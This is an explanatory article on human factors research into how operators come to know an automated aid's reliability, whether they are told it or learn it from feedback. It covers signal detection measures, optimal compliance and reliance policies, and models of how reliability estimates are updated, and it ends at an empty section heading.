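# Telling operators how reliable an automated aid is, compared with letting them learn it from experience

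## What is an automated aid's reliability, and how can an operator come to know it?

An automated aid gives a human operator a recommendation, an alert or a classification, which the operator may follow, check or ignore. Examples include baggage scanners, collision alarms and software that picks out targets in aerial photographs. All of them make mistakes, so an operator needs some idea of how often a given aid is right. Someone can tell the operator a figure, or the operator can estimate it by watching the aid succeed and fail. Researchers in human factors, the study of how people work with machines, have run experiments on both.

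One of these experiments, reported in *Not all information is equal* (Du, Huang and Yang, 2019), put university students in charge of a simulated swarm of drones. In each ten-second trial, the student used a joystick to hold a drifting green circle on a crosshair, and also had to report whether a person, the "threat", appeared in any of four photographs from the drones. The photographs were on a separate display that took half a second to switch to, and the student could not see the crosshair while looking at them. An imperfect threat detector assisted the student. When it recognised a person, it showed a red alert and a synthetic voice said "Danger". Otherwise it stayed silent.

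A student who hears "Danger" can report a threat at once and keep steering, or take some time away from steering to check the photographs. The better choice depends on how reliable the detector is.

### Four outcomes and five figures

On any trial a threat is either there or not, and the detector either alerts or stays silent. Signal detection theory, the standard mathematical treatment of decisions about uncertain signals, names the four combinations. In the less reliable of its two settings, the drone detector produced these counts in a block of 50 trials:

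| | Threat present | No threat | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detector alerts | 13 hits | 11 false alarms | 24 |
| Detector silent | 2 misses | 24 correct rejections | 26 |
| Total | 15 | 35 | 50 |

From this one table Du and colleagues calculate five different figures, each of which somebody might reasonably call the detector's reliability.

| Figure | What it measures | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
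| Overall success rate | Share of all outputs that are correct | (13 + 24) ÷ 50 | 74% |
| Positive predictive value | Chance that an alert is true | 13 ÷ (13 + 11) | 54% |
| Negative predictive value | Chance that a silence is true | 24 ÷ (24 + 2) | 92% |
| Hit rate | Share of threats the detector flags | 13 ÷ (13 + 2) | 87% |
| Correct rejection rate | Share of threat-free trials it leaves unflagged | 24 ÷ (24 + 11) | 69% |

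All five are true of the same detector on the same 50 trials, so it would be truthful for its manufacturer to advertise 92% or for a critic to complain of 54%.

When asking how reliable something is, most people have its overall success rate in mind, but that figure does not show what kinds of errors it makes. A detector that never alerted would be right on the 35 trials without a threat, for an overall success rate of 70%. The working detector scores only four percentage points higher, although it finds 13 of the 15 threats and the one that never alerts finds none.

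The other four figures form two pairs that are easy to confuse. Hit rate and correct rejection rate measure how often the detector responds correctly to a given state of the world. The hit rate, for example, is how often it alerts when there is a threat. The predictive values measure how often a given output is correct, such as how often there is a threat when the detector alerts. When an operator hears "Danger", the chance of a real threat is the predictive value, 54%, even though the hit rate is 87%.

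What connects the two pairs is the base rate, meaning how often a threat is present at all. Here it is 15 in 50, or 30%. Bayes' theorem gives the conversion, in which the false alarm rate is 100% minus the correct rejection rate:

positive predictive value = (hit rate × base rate) ÷ (hit rate × base rate + false alarm rate × (1 − base rate))

With the drone detector's numbers this is 0.26 ÷ (0.26 + 0.22), which gives the same 54%. If the same detector is used where only one set of photographs in a hundred contains a person, 1,000 sets will include 10 with a threat, of which it flags about 9, and 990 without, of which it wrongly flags about 311. Fewer than 3% of its alerts are then true, even though its hit rate and correct rejection rate have not changed.

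A much better detector has the same problem. Du and colleagues give the example of an airport scanner with a hit rate and a correct rejection rate of 95% each, in an airport where 1% of bags contain a threat. Only 16% of its alarms are true. Schuler (2024) notes in *Navigating Imperfect Automation* that hazards are typically rare in real work and that researchers make them more common in the laboratory. A predictive value from a laboratory task will therefore not carry over to a workplace where threats are rarer, even if the aid is identical.

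Two other measures describe how the detector works. Sensitivity, written d′, is how well it separates threats from non-threats. A d′ of zero means it is guessing, and Schuler puts near-perfect performance at about 5. The response criterion, written c, is how much evidence it needs before it alerts, and is negative for a detector that alerts readily. Du and colleagues set d′ at 1.5 and c at −0.25, which is why the detector gave 24 alerts for 15 threats. A stricter criterion would have removed some false alarms but caused more misses, without changing sensitivity. In their other setting, they doubled d′ to 3 and the overall success rate rose to 90%, but 4 of the 18 alerts were still false. Both measures also apply to people, so researchers can compare an operator, an aid, and the two working together on one scale.

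### Belief, trust and use

Suppose a student in the drone task believes that about half of the alerts are true. That belief is different from feeling comfortable leaving the photographs to the detector, and from actually leaving them to it. *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004), a widely cited review, separates the three. It defines trust as the attitude that an agent (a person or a machine) will help someone reach their goals when the situation is uncertain and leaves them vulnerable. Beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions become behaviour as far as circumstances allow. An operator can trust an aid and still not use it, because there is no time to engage it or because engaging it takes more effort than it saves. *How do humans learn about the reliability of automation?* (Strickland, Farrell and colleagues, 2024) treats the belief about reliability as a particularly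 important part of trust, alongside influences such as personality, workload and the risk attached to the decision.

The separation matters in practice because rated trust can stay the same while behaviour changes. In *Calibrating Trust, Reliance and Dependence in Variable-Reliability Automation* (Holland, Perry and Neyedli, 2024), 80 online participants judged whether a picture held more blue or more orange squares. They answered, saw an aid's answer, and could then change their own. Over 300 trials the aid's reliability rose from 50% to 100% for half of them and fell from 100% to 50% for the rest. Willingness to switch to the aid's answer drifted upwards in the first group and downwards in the second, while rated trust showed no reliable change in either. The drift was slight, and only the difference between the two groups' trends was statistically significant, not either trend alone. The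 experiment is therefore better evidence that use can change without a change in trust ratings than that people adjust their use well.

Use itself needs dividing, since an alert and a silence call for different behaviour. In 2004 Meyer, in *Conceptual issues in the study of dynamic hazard warnings*, distinguished two responses to a warning system, compliance and reliance. Compliance is acting on an alert, and reliance is holding back from action because there has been no alert. Du and colleagues measure both strictly. A student complies by reporting a threat after "Danger" without looking at the photographs, and relies by neither reporting nor looking when the detector is silent. With this detector it would be reasonable to do a lot of relying and rather little complying, because 92% of silences are true and only 54% of alerts. (Other writers, Lee and See among them, call any following of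 an aid "reliance"; "use" is the clearer word for the general case.)

The remaining option is cross-checking, which means looking at the raw evidence before accepting or rejecting the aid's output. Operators who have no access to that evidence can only follow the aid or disregard it, as Schuler explains. For the rest, checking takes time and effort, and in the drone task it interferes with steering. In many tasks, including the one with blue and orange squares, everybody sees the raw evidence on every trial. Nobody can then be said to follow the aid blindly, so Holland and colleagues measured a switching rate, the share of disagreements in which a participant gave way to the aid. This is a different quantity from a compliance rate, so a compliance rate of 50% in one experiment should not be compared directly with a switching rate of 50% in another.

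### Under-use, over-use and calibration

The usual terms for poor use of automation come from a 1997 review by Parasuraman and Riley. They use "misuse" for over-reliance (over-use) and "disuse" for neglect or underutilisation (under-use). They say disuse is commonly caused by false alarms, which often occur because whoever set the alarm's threshold did not consider the base rate.

Whether an operator over-uses or under-uses an aid depends on more than the aid's reliability. Schuler describes a view that compares the aid's reliability with the operator's own accuracy without help. On this view, if an aid is right 74% of the time, an operator who would be right 60% of the time alone under-uses it by ignoring it, while one who would be right 85% of the time alone over-uses it by always deferring to it. The operator therefore has to estimate both the aid's accuracy and their own, and an error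 about either can lead to the wrong choice. *Operators' automation usage decisions*, a 2002 book chapter, points out another cause of over-use and under-use, which is that operators sometimes fail to notice that they can choose between the automated and the manual method.

Calibration is the match between what the operator thinks or does and what the aid can do. Lee and See apply the word to trust. They call trust that exceeds the aid's capabilities overtrust, which may lead to misuse, and trust that falls short of them distrust, which may lead to disuse. They also define resolution, which is how finely trust distinguishes between levels of capability. An operator with poor resolution trusts a mediocre aid about as much as an excellent one. An operator's beliefs about the aid and use of it can also be well or badly calibrated, and good calibration in one respect does not guarantee it in another.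 For example, a student may know the 54% figure and still report a threat at every alert, or at none.

### Being told, and finding out

Stated reliability is a figure someone else gives the operator, while learned reliability is the operator's own estimate from watching the aid's results. *Understanding the Effect of Accuracy on Trust in Machine Learning Models* (Yin, Wortman Vaughan and Wallach, 2019) makes nearly the same distinction for machine-learning models, between "stated" and "observed" accuracy.

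Operators can be told about an aid's reliability in more or less detail. Du and colleagues had each student work out an example of the relevant figure, then announced the exact percentages before the task and kept them on the screen throughout. In *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability*, an experiment with an aid that recommended plans for uncrewed vehicles, participants heard only that it was "highly reliable" or "only reasonably reliable", while the true figures were 90% and 65%. People may well differ over what percentage "reasonably reliable" means.

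A stated reliability figure is useful to an operator only if someone measured it on cases with known answers that resemble the ones the operator will face. In a study by Yin and colleagues, accurate figures differed from what participants experienced. They built four models to predict whether people at a speed-dating event would want to meet again, and tested them on 500 people whose data was not used in training. The models' accuracies were 60%, 70%, 90% and 95%, and the researchers truthfully told different participants different figures. But all four models made identical predictions on the 40 cases that participants then judged, and were right on 80% of the first 20.

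Outside the laboratory the gap can be much wider. *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate* (Defense One, 2021) describes an experimental target-recognition program that did well under perfect conditions and very badly after a subtle change to them. Its accuracy in real conditions was roughly 25%, according to Military Times, while its own confidence estimate was 90%. Because the 90% was not a test result, the case is a warning about where a stated figure comes from as well as about changed conditions.

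To learn an aid's reliability from experience, an operator has to find out whether the aid was right. Strickland and colleagues treat each such observation as the unit of learning. Experimenters often provide outcome feedback, a message after each decision that gives the correct answer, but operators in ordinary work may not get it. They can cross-check the aid's outputs instead, but an operator who doesn't check when the aid raises no alert may never learn that it missed something.

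Even complete feedback leaves a lot of uncertainty when the cases are few. If 54% of a detector's alerts are true and an operator keeps a perfect tally of 24 alerts, the percentage in the tally will typically be off by about ten percentage points by chance alone. The true figure can also change while the operator is counting. Strickland and colleagues list changes of environment, sensor noise and deliberate attacks among the causes.

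Operators can also see every outcome without changing how much they trust the aid. In *The Influence of Performance Feedback on Trust and Self-Confidence*, Holland and Neyedli (2025) repeated the blue-and-orange task, showing the correct answer after each trial, and participants' trust ratings still did not rise or fall with the aid's reliability. However, they never asked participants to estimate that reliability, so participants may have noticed it change without trusting the aid any more or less.

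Few experiments separate being told an aid's reliability from learning it through experience. The students in Du and colleagues' experiment knew the figure in advance and also learned after every trial whether they had been right. In one of the three experiments that Strickland and colleagues analyse, participants first heard that the aid had been 90% reliable in the past, then received feedback on every decision, including during a stretch in which its reliability fell without warning to 70%, 50% or 30%. Such designs can compare a figure plus experience with experience alone, and the advantage of the figure should shrink as the uninformed group learns from feedback. A cleaner test needs a period with no feedback. Yin and colleagues' participants made 20 predictions before learning anything about how often the model had been right, so on those 20 they had no observed track record to weigh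 against the stated figure.

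## How should an operator use an aid of known reliability?

Even when an operator knows how reliable an aid is and believes the figure, the best policy for when to follow the aid also depends on whether the operator can see other evidence. It depends too on the consequences of mistakes and the effort of checking. Researchers calculate this policy and compare real operators with it to judge whether they under-use or over-use the aid, so these judgements depend on the calculation being right.

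### Operators who cannot check

In *User Settings of Cue Thresholds for Binary Categorization Decisions*, Botzer, Meyer and colleagues had participants run a simulated production line and decide whether to make each item or discard it as faulty. Their only information about each item was a red or green light. Every red light looks the same to an operator in this position, so if one is worth responding to, all of them are.

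Whether it is worth responding depends on the positive predictive value and on two costs, each counted as the loss compared with the correct decision. A response to a false alert is needless, and ignoring a true one is a miss. Responding has the lower expected cost when

positive predictive value > cost of a needless response ÷ (cost of a needless response + cost of a miss)

If a miss is four times as bad as a needless response, the threshold is 1 ÷ 5, or 20%. The drone detector described earlier is well above it, with 54% of its alerts true, so a student who had no access to the photographs should report a threat at every alert, although nearly half would be false. The airport scanner, at 16%, falls below the threshold, but few people would consider a missed weapon only four times as bad as a needless search, and a ratio slightly above five would justify searching at every alert. With the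 four-to-one ratio, the operator should stay passive when the aid is silent as long as the chance of a target is under 20%, which means a negative predictive value above 80%.

Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek (2014), in *Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms*, call this all-or-nothing policy "extreme responding". They contrast it with probability matching, in which operators who hear that 80% of alarms are true follow about 80% of them. Matching lowers accuracy. Suppose an aid is right 70% of the time and both kinds of error are equally serious. An operator who always follows it is right 70% of the time. One who follows it on a random 70% of occasions is right only 58% of the time, 49% from following correct outputs (0.7 × 0.7) and 9% from rejecting wrong ones (0.3 × 0.3). The outputs this operator rejects are no more likely to be wrong than the rest, so each rejection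 exchanges a 70% chance of being right for a 30% chance. The loss from matching peaks at 12.5 percentage points, for an aid that is 75% reliable, and is still 8 points at 90%.

Considering each piece of advice helps only if the operator can tell good advice from bad. *When Should a Decision Maker Ignore the Advice of a Decision Aid?* (Lehner, Mullin and Cohen, 2013) gives a hypothetical example of an aid that is right 70% of the time and a user who is right 60% of the time alone. The user considers the advice and accepts half of it. This leaves less time to solve the problems where the user rejects the advice, so accuracy on those falls to 40%. Overall accuracy is then 55%, worse than either the aid or the user alone.

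They then let the user discriminate a little, accepting 70% of the correct advice and 30% of the wrong advice. Accuracy rises to 66%, which is higher than the unaided user's but still lower than the aid's. In another example, the aid is right only 55% of the time, but the user accepts 90% of its correct advice and 10% of its wrong advice. Together they reach 68%, better than either alone. An operator who can tell when an aid is wrong may therefore gain more from a mediocre aid than an undiscriminating operator gains from a better one.

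### Operators who also see the evidence

An operator can examine the raw evidence to distinguish signal from noise. The aid's output should then shift the operator's response criterion, which is the amount of evidence needed before saying yes. The operator should need less evidence after an alert and more when the aid is silent. Robinson and Sorkin proposed this in 1985 as the contingent criterion model.

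The size of the best shift is easiest to see in log odds, the natural logarithm of the odds that something is true. Suppose that targets are present half the time, that the two kinds of error are equally serious, and that the aid is right with probability r whether or not there is a target. Its answer then shifts the log odds by ln(r ÷ (1 − r)), which is 2.2 for a 90% aid, 0.4 for a 60% aid and zero for a 50% aid. The operator adds this amount to the log odds from their own evidence after an alert, subtracts it after a silence, and says yes if the result is positive. To overrule a silence from the 90% aid, the log odds from the operator's own evidence must be greater than 2.2.

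An operator with a d′ of 1 would be right 69% of the time alone. With the 90% aid, the operator's best possible accuracy is about 90.1%, barely higher than the 90% from simply following the aid. With the 60% aid, it is about 70.5%, slightly better than working alone and well above the 60% from always following the aid. *Calculating Optimal d’ for Aided Conditions*, an online supplement to a recent experiment, sets out the steps.

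We can also calculate how often this operator should overrule each aid. The operator's own first answer would differ from the 90% aid's on about 35 trials in 100, but the evidence would be strong enough to justify overruling the aid on fewer than one trial in 100. The operator's first answer would differ from the 60% aid's on about 46 trials in 100, and the operator should overrule the aid on 32 of those 46.

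These calculations assume that the operator keeps track of how strong the evidence is. *Optimizing group judgmental accuracy*, by Shapley and Grofman, covers judges who give only yes-or-no votes. If the judges err independently and either answer is equally likely beforehand, the best rule weights each vote by the same log odds, ln(p ÷ (1 − p)), where p is the judge's chance of being right. With two judges, the one with the larger weight wins every disagreement. An operator who reduces the evidence to a yes or no before looking at the aid's answer can therefore do no better than the more accurate of the two, operator or aid, would do alone.

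When an aid makes one kind of error more than the other, the operator should shift the cutoff by different amounts after an alert and after a silence. Meyer and Kuchar (2020), in *Maximal benefits and possible detrimental effects of binary decision aids*, give an example in which the aid and the operator both have a d′ of 1, the aid alerts readily, and a false alarm costs half as much as a miss. Because misses cost more, the operator's best cutoff without the aid is low, at −0.69. It should fall to −1.32 after an alert and rise to 0.31 after a silence. The shift is larger after a silence because an aid that alerts this readily is seldom silent when there is a target. In log odds, the gap between the two cutoffs depends only on the aid's hit and false alarm rates, not on the costs or the operator's sensitivity. But a less sensitive operator must move the cutoff further along the scale of evidence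 to get the same gap. An operator whose evidence is worthless should always go by the aid's output, which is the all-or-nothing rule again.

An aid can be so reliable that the operator does best to follow it even when they disagree. Douer, Redlich and Meyer (2019), in *Objective and Subjective Responsibility of a Control-Room Worker*, analysed a dairy in Israel where a sensor alerts the control room when a milk container is empty and ready for cleaning. Only about one alert in 4,000 is false. Starting the cleaning while there is still milk inside loses about 5,040 shekels' worth of milk and detergent, while walking over to inspect an empty container costs about 750 shekels in delay. Operators often remember when they last filled a container, and they put their chance of judging its state correctly at 90%. But even when an operator disagrees with an alert, the chance that the container is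 empty is 99.8%. The expected loss is about 11 shekels from complying and about 748 from going to look, so the best policy is to comply every time.

### Combining graded judgements, and the poorer strategies

An aid with a yes-or-no output hides how close the call was. A reading just above its threshold produces the same alert as one far above it. If the aid instead displayed the strength of its evidence, the operator could give more weight to its confident answers. The best combination of two independent graded judgements has a sensitivity of

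combined d′ = √(operator's d′² + aid's d′²)

Researchers often trace this standard to *Signal Detection Analysis of the Ideal Group* (Sorkin and Dai, 1994). For an operator and an aid with a d′ of 1 each, it gives a combined d′ of 1.41. Meyer and Kuchar calculate that the pair can reach at most about 1.3 with a yes-or-no aid, even when the designer chooses the aid's threshold to suit the pair. Their approximation for such aids subtracts 0.3 × operator's d′ × aid's d′ under the square root. The gain is largest when the operator and aid are about equally good. An operator with a d′ of 1 and an aid with a d′ of 2 together reach only 2.06, compared with 2 for the aid alone.

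Bartlett and McCarley (2017), in *Benchmarking Aided Decision Making in a Signal Detection Task*, assembled seven models of how an operator might use an aid, so that they could compare real performance with each. Besides the optimal weighting just described and the optimal criterion shift, they include these:

- Equal weighting: the operator averages the two graded judgements without regard to which is better. Combined d′ is the sum of the two sensitivities divided by √2.
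- Best decides: the operator always goes with whichever of the two is more accurate.
- Probability matching: when the two disagree, the operator defers to the aid on a share of occasions equal to its reliability.
- Coin flip: the operator settles every disagreement at random.
- Either says yes: the team reports a target unless both the operator and the aid judge that there is none.

The coin-flip model comes from Bahrami and colleagues, who studied pairs of people making joint decisions. The table applies the formulas to an operator who is right 69% of the time when working alone. It assumes that yes and no are correct equally often, that misses and false alarms are equally serious, that the operator and the aid make errors independently, and that neither is biased towards yes or no.

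| Strategy | With a 90% aid | With a 69% aid | With a 60% aid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimal weighting, graded aid | 91.6% | 76.0% | 71.2% |
| Optimal criterion shift, yes-or-no aid | 90.1% | 74.2% | 70.5% |
| Equal weighting, graded aid | 89.6% | 76.0% | 70.3% |
| Best decides | 90.0% | 69.1% | 69.1% |
| Probability matching | 87.9% | 69.1% | 63.7% |
| Coin flip | 79.6% | 69.1% | 64.6% |

With the 90% aid, equal weighting does slightly worse than following the aid alone. The formula for equal weighting also appears in *Haptic communication optimises joint decisions and affords implicit confidence sharing*, a study of human pairs. It implies that equal weighting beats the better judge only if the weaker one has at least about 41% of the better one's sensitivity, and here the operator has 39% of the aid's. With the 60% aid, probability matching and coin flips do worse than ignoring the aid.

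The table leaves out the either-says-yes rule because that rule is biased towards yes by design. Under these assumptions, it produces as many correct answers as a coin flip, but with fewer misses and more false alarms, so it could suit a task in which misses are very harmful.

All these figures probably overstate how well the combinations perform. A second opinion is less useful if the operator and the aid tend to fail on the same cases, which Meyer and Kuchar expect to be common. Lehner and colleagues conclude that designing an aid to imitate human experts may be a mistake.

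Giving the aid the wrong weight can also cost more than the aid could have added. Meyer and Kuchar varied the operator's criterion shift from far too small to far too large. Too small a shift leaves the pair performing like the operator alone, and too large a shift leaves it performing like the aid alone. It follows that leaning too heavily on a weak aid is harmful, while neglecting it costs little. With a strong aid the danger is neglect. When the two are about equally good, neither error takes the pair below what each could do alone. (The experiments they review suggest that people usually shift too little for valid aids and too much for worthless ones, and *Leaving money on the table* (2025) found the largest shortfall with the most reliable aid.)

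### What counts as over-use?

Studies of machine-learning advisers often define appropriate reliance as accepting advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. In *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) object that this means judging people by information they did not have. Someone who sensibly follows an aid that is right 90% of the time will accept nearly all of its errors, and under the usual definition each one counts as over-reliance. Guo and colleagues instead measure how often people follow the advice when it differs from their own answer. They define the appropriate rate as that of a rational decision-maker with the same information, so a higher rate is over-reliance and a lower one is under-reliance.

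On this definition, the operator with a d′ of 1 should defer to the 90% aid in about 98% of disagreements and to the 60% aid in about 30%. An operator who deferred as often as each aid is said to be correct, in 90% and 60% of disagreements, would rely too little on the 90% aid and too much on the 60% aid.

An operator can follow an aid as often as they should and still choose the wrong cases. Guo and colleagues therefore distinguish between the loss from following the aid too often or too rarely and the loss from misjudging when to follow it. They measure both in payoffs, because following the aid far more or less often than is ideal can do almost no harm when the operator and the aid are about equally likely to be right.

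### When checking has a price

So far the operator either could not see the evidence or could see it without any loss. For tasks like the drone one, where checking interrupts other work, Schuler sets out a rule proposed by Yang, which assumes that a check always reveals the truth. Checking is best when the loss from it is smaller than both the expected loss from complying and the expected loss from ignoring the alert. In Schuler's example, a correct decision gains as much as an error loses, and a check loses half that amount. The operator should then ignore alerts if fewer than 25% are true, check them if between 25% and 75% are true, and comply without checking if more than 75% are true.

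Suppose that a check carries a loss of 0.4, on the earlier scale where a needless response carries a loss of 1 and a miss a loss of 4. Complying with an alert from the drone detector has an expected loss of 0.46, so the operator should check it, but accepting a silence has an expected loss of only 0.31, so the operator should accept it without checking. If a check carries a loss of more than 0.8, no alert is worth checking whatever its predictive value, and the 20% rule applies again.

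When the two errors are equally serious, checking alerts is most valuable if half of them are true. Manzey and colleagues point out that an operator can be equally confident of what an alert means whether 10% or 90% of an alarm system's alerts are true.

The second task can also justify following an aid that contributes nothing to detection. In Schuler's version of the drone task, students could earn up to ten points per trial for steering and five for detection. A student who accepts a few detection errors to keep steering may earn more points overall. That student would appear to over-use the aid if judged on detection alone.

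### What a stated figure leaves out

An operator who hears only that an aid is "90% accurate" still needs other information, including their own accuracy, to apply any of these rules. An operator who is right 69% of the time alone should overrule the 90% aid on fewer than one trial in 100. One who is right 84% of the time alone should overrule it on about six in 100, and can reach 93% accuracy with its help. Bartlett and McCarley told their participants that the aid was right 93% of the time, but also gave them 50 practice trials without it, with feedback after each.

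The aid's reliability also doesn't tell the operator the base rate. If only one case in 100 is a target, the log odds start at −4.6. An alert from a 90% reliable aid adds 2.2, which raises the chance of a target to only about 8%. With costs of 1 and 4, an operator with no other evidence should ignore the alert. An operator who mistook the 90% for the chance that the alert was true would act on it.

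The figure also leaves out the consequences of the operator's decision, which may differ for the operator and the employer. Douer and colleagues told five people at the dairy about an operator who complied with a false alert and ruined a container of milk. The control-room operator among them thought the action mostly correct. The shift supervisor, the quality manager and the finance chief thought it wrong and held the operator fully responsible. By the dairy's own figures, an operator who doubts an alert should check only if a mistaken cleaning costs more than about 330,000 shekels, but an operator who expects to be blamed may well check anyway.

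## What do operators learn from experience alone?

An operator who isn't told how reliable an aid is must estimate it from the aid's results, and chance limits how accurate that estimate can be. Suppose an aid is right 90% of the time, and the operator has seen 40 of its outputs and learned the correct answer each time. Even if the operator keeps a perfect tally, the estimate has a standard error (its typical distance from the truth) of √(0.9 × 0.1 ÷ 40), or about 4.7 percentage points. An aid that is right only 80% of the time would still get 36 or more of 40 outputs right about one time in 13. Halving the standard error takes four times as many outputs. Formal testing can be much more precise. Yin and colleagues tested their speed-dating models on 500 cases, which gives a standard error of 1.3 points for a model that is 90% accurate.

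Operators can also learn the overall success rate most easily, because every output counts towards it. They can estimate the hit rate only from trials with a target. In the drone task, 30% of trials contained a threat, so 40 trials would include 12 threats, and an estimate of the 87% hit rate from those 12 would have a standard error of about ten percentage points. If one case in 100 is a target, the first 40 cases have a two-in-three chance of containing no target.

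Small changes in reliability are even harder to detect. *Psychometric Characterization of Silent Reliability Degradation Detection in Automated Decision Aids* reports an experiment in which 60 people used aids that started at 75% or 90% reliability and then, without warning, lost 5 points, lost 10 points or stayed the same. The analysis covers up to 100 outputs. An aid that falls from 90% to 85% makes an average of 15 errors in 100 outputs instead of 10, but an aid that stays at 90% makes 15 or more about 7% of the time. An aid that falls from 75% to 70% makes an average of 30 errors instead of 25, but an aid that stays at 75% makes 30 or more about 15% of the time.

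Without outcome feedback or cross-checking, operators can't count how often the aid is right. Their only clue is how often it agrees with their own judgement, which is a weak guide to its reliability. The operator in the previous section who was right 69% of the time alone would agree with the 90% aid on about 65% of trials and with the 60% aid on about 54%. Even if the operator knows their own accuracy exactly, an estimate of the aid's reliability based on agreement over 40 trials has a standard error of about 20 points. Reducing this to 4.7 points would take nearly 700 trials.

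Operators who have to spot the aid's errors will also miss some. If an aid makes ten errors in 100 outputs and the operator notices six, it will appear to be 94% reliable instead of 90%. *The Influence of Exposure and Error Type on Estimates of Automation Reliability* (*Human Factors*, 2026) varied how much people saw of a decision support system and how conspicuous its errors were. It assessed their reliability estimates for sensitivity and calibration. Sensitivity here means how well the estimates distinguish between levels of reliability, which corresponds to what Lee and See call resolution in trust, not to d′. Someone who estimates a 90% reliable aid at 75% and a 70% reliable aid at 55% is sensitive to the difference but badly calibrated.

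### An estimate after every output

The most detailed evidence on learning from experience comes from three experiments with a simulated maritime task. Hutchinson, Strickland and colleagues (2022) reported the second and third in *Human behavioral response to fluctuating automation reliability*, and Strickland and colleagues later reanalysed all three together. The reanalysis covers 240 students in eight groups and excludes another 20 who seemed not to be engaging with the reliability question.

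Participants sorted vessels on a chart into six types using a set of rules. For each vessel, they classified it themselves, rated their confidence, saw the aid's recommendation and accepted or rejected it. They then learned the correct answer and used a slider to estimate the probability that the aid's next classification would be correct. Most earlier studies had asked for such estimates only after a block of trials, which hides the effect of any single result.

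The aid's reliability changed without warning in all but one group:

- In the first experiment, the aid was right on 90% of the first 40 vessels for one group and on 60% for the other. It was then right on 75% of the remaining 80 for both.
- In the second, one group had a 75% aid for all 160 vessels. For the other two groups, reliability alternated between 95% and 55% every 40 vessels, with one group starting high and the other low.
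- The third is the experiment mentioned earlier, in which a 90% aid fell to 70%, 50% or 30%, depending on the group. The fall lasted from the 41st to the 80th of 160 vessels. Only these participants heard a figure beforehand.

On average, participants' estimates of the aid's reliability moved towards the true level but lagged behind it and never fully reached it. Estimates also rose after a correct output and fell after an error. Participants who had been through a period of low reliability gave lower estimates even when the aid was performing well again.

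Participants accepted more advice when they thought the aid was more reliable than their own classifications, as they should, given the comparison in the previous section. But Hutchinson and colleagues found that after a period of low reliability, participants' estimates of the aid's reliability and their acceptance rates diverged.

### How one result changes the estimate

Strickland and colleagues fitted eight models to each participant's series of estimates. One was a baseline in which the participant learned nothing. The others differed mainly in how much weight they gave to old results.

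In the Bayesian model, the learner assumes that the aid's reliability is fixed. They begin as if they had already seen *p* correct outputs and *q* wrong ones, and add each real result to the count:

estimate = (p + correct outputs) ÷ (p + q + all outputs)

This is the average of a beta distribution. With *p* at 8 and *q* at 2, the learner starts at 80%, and one error lowers the estimate to 73%. If the learner instead first sees 40 outputs, 36 of them correct, the estimate rises to 88%, and an error after that lowers it by less than two percentage points. This method is sensible for an aid whose reliability never changes. But if reliability then fell to 30% for the next 40 outputs, the estimate would still be 62% after them.

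The delta rule, which psychologists use to describe many kinds of learning, moves the estimate a fixed fraction of the way towards the latest result. A correct output counts as 100% and an error as 0%:

new estimate = old estimate + learning rate × (result − old estimate)

With a learning rate of 0.03, an error lowers an estimate of 80% to 77.6%, and a correct output raises it to 80.6%. Each result loses half its influence after about 23 more outputs. The starting estimate fades at the same rate and still carries 30% of the weight after 40 outputs. By then, an operator who starts with an estimate of 70% for an aid that is 95% reliable will on average have reached only about 88%.

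Slow learning therefore explains much of the lag. *Decision-making efficiency with aided information* notes that people often underestimate imperfect aids, and suggests that they expect flawless performance and react strongly to errors. People who start with a middling estimate and learn slowly would also underestimate a very good aid, but they would overestimate a poor one. A learner who starts with an estimate of 67% for an aid that is 55% reliable, and has a learning rate of 0.01 (roughly the averages for the group in the second experiment that started low), would still estimate about 63% after 40 outputs.

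A higher learning rate makes the estimate follow changes in reliability faster, but also makes it vary more by chance. If the aid's reliability is constant, the delta rule's estimate eventually becomes as precise as a tally of (2 − learning rate) ÷ learning rate outputs. That is about 66 outputs at a learning rate of 0.03, and fewer than five at 0.35.

The two-kernel delta rule combines a slow learner and a fast one. Both start from the same estimate and update after every output. The person reports the slow estimate unless the gap between the two exceeds a threshold, which suggests that the aid has changed, and then reports the fast one. The group whose aid began at 90% in the first experiment had average learning rates of 0.03 and 0.35 and a threshold of 0.31, or 31 percentage points. Starting from 80%, the model with these values works as follows:

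| Latest output | Slow estimate | Fast estimate | Gap (points) | Reported estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | 80.0% | 80.0% | 0 | 80.0% |
| Error | 77.6% | 52.0% | 25.6 | 77.6% |
| Error | 75.3% | 33.8% | 41.5 | 33.8% |
| Correct | 76.0% | 57.0% | 19.0 | 76.0% |

The first error barely changes the estimate, a second in a row more than halves it, and one correct output then restores most of the loss. If errors come at random, a 90% reliable aid has about a 30% chance of making two in a row at least once in 40 outputs, so the estimate can easily drop this sharply when the aid's reliability hasn't changed. These values are averages over participants who differed a good deal, so few will have shown exactly this pattern.

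In the change-point model, learners don't update their estimate of the aid's reliability continuously, but keep it until the results look too unlikely for it to be right. They then consider whether the aid changed at some earlier moment and, if so, count only the results since then. If the evidence doesn't support a new change, they may reconsider the last change they inferred and count the older results again. An operator who correctly dates a fall in reliability can therefore stop counting a long good record at once, instead of waiting for its influence to fade.

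In the remaining three models, the person relies on memory. In one, they recall a single past result, most likely a recent one, and base the whole estimate on it. In another, they use either the last result or the average of all results. In the third, they look for earlier occasions when the aid produced the same short run of successes and errors as it just has, and recall what came next.

Strickland and colleagues compared the models using a score that rewards a close fit and penalises extra parameters. The two-kernel delta rule ranked first in seven of the eight groups. In the eighth, it ranked second to the single-memory model because of one participant with an unusual pattern of answers. The ordinary delta rule fit the data fairly well but could not reproduce both the jumps after single results and the slower drift towards the true level. The Bayesian model fit poorly because it gives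 the latest result no special weight.

Reacting strongly to the latest result did not help participants predict the next output, although it would make sense with an aid that is liable to fail suddenly, for example because of a cyber-attack. The experimenters had fixed the number of correct outputs in each small set of vessels, so an error made the next output slightly more likely to be right. In the group that began with a 90% reliable aid, no set of eight among the first 40 vessels contained more than one error, so after an error every remaining output in that set was certain to be correct. Participants had no reason to know this, but it means the swings in their estimates were not a response to any real pattern.

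People can also use feedback to learn more than an aid's overall success rate. *Learning to Trust* (2026) uses the Rescorla–Wagner rule, another name for the delta rule, to describe how people learn what an AI's displayed confidence means. Participants improved during the task under all four relations between confidence and accuracy, including one in which higher confidence signalled lower accuracy.

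### People whose estimates do not move

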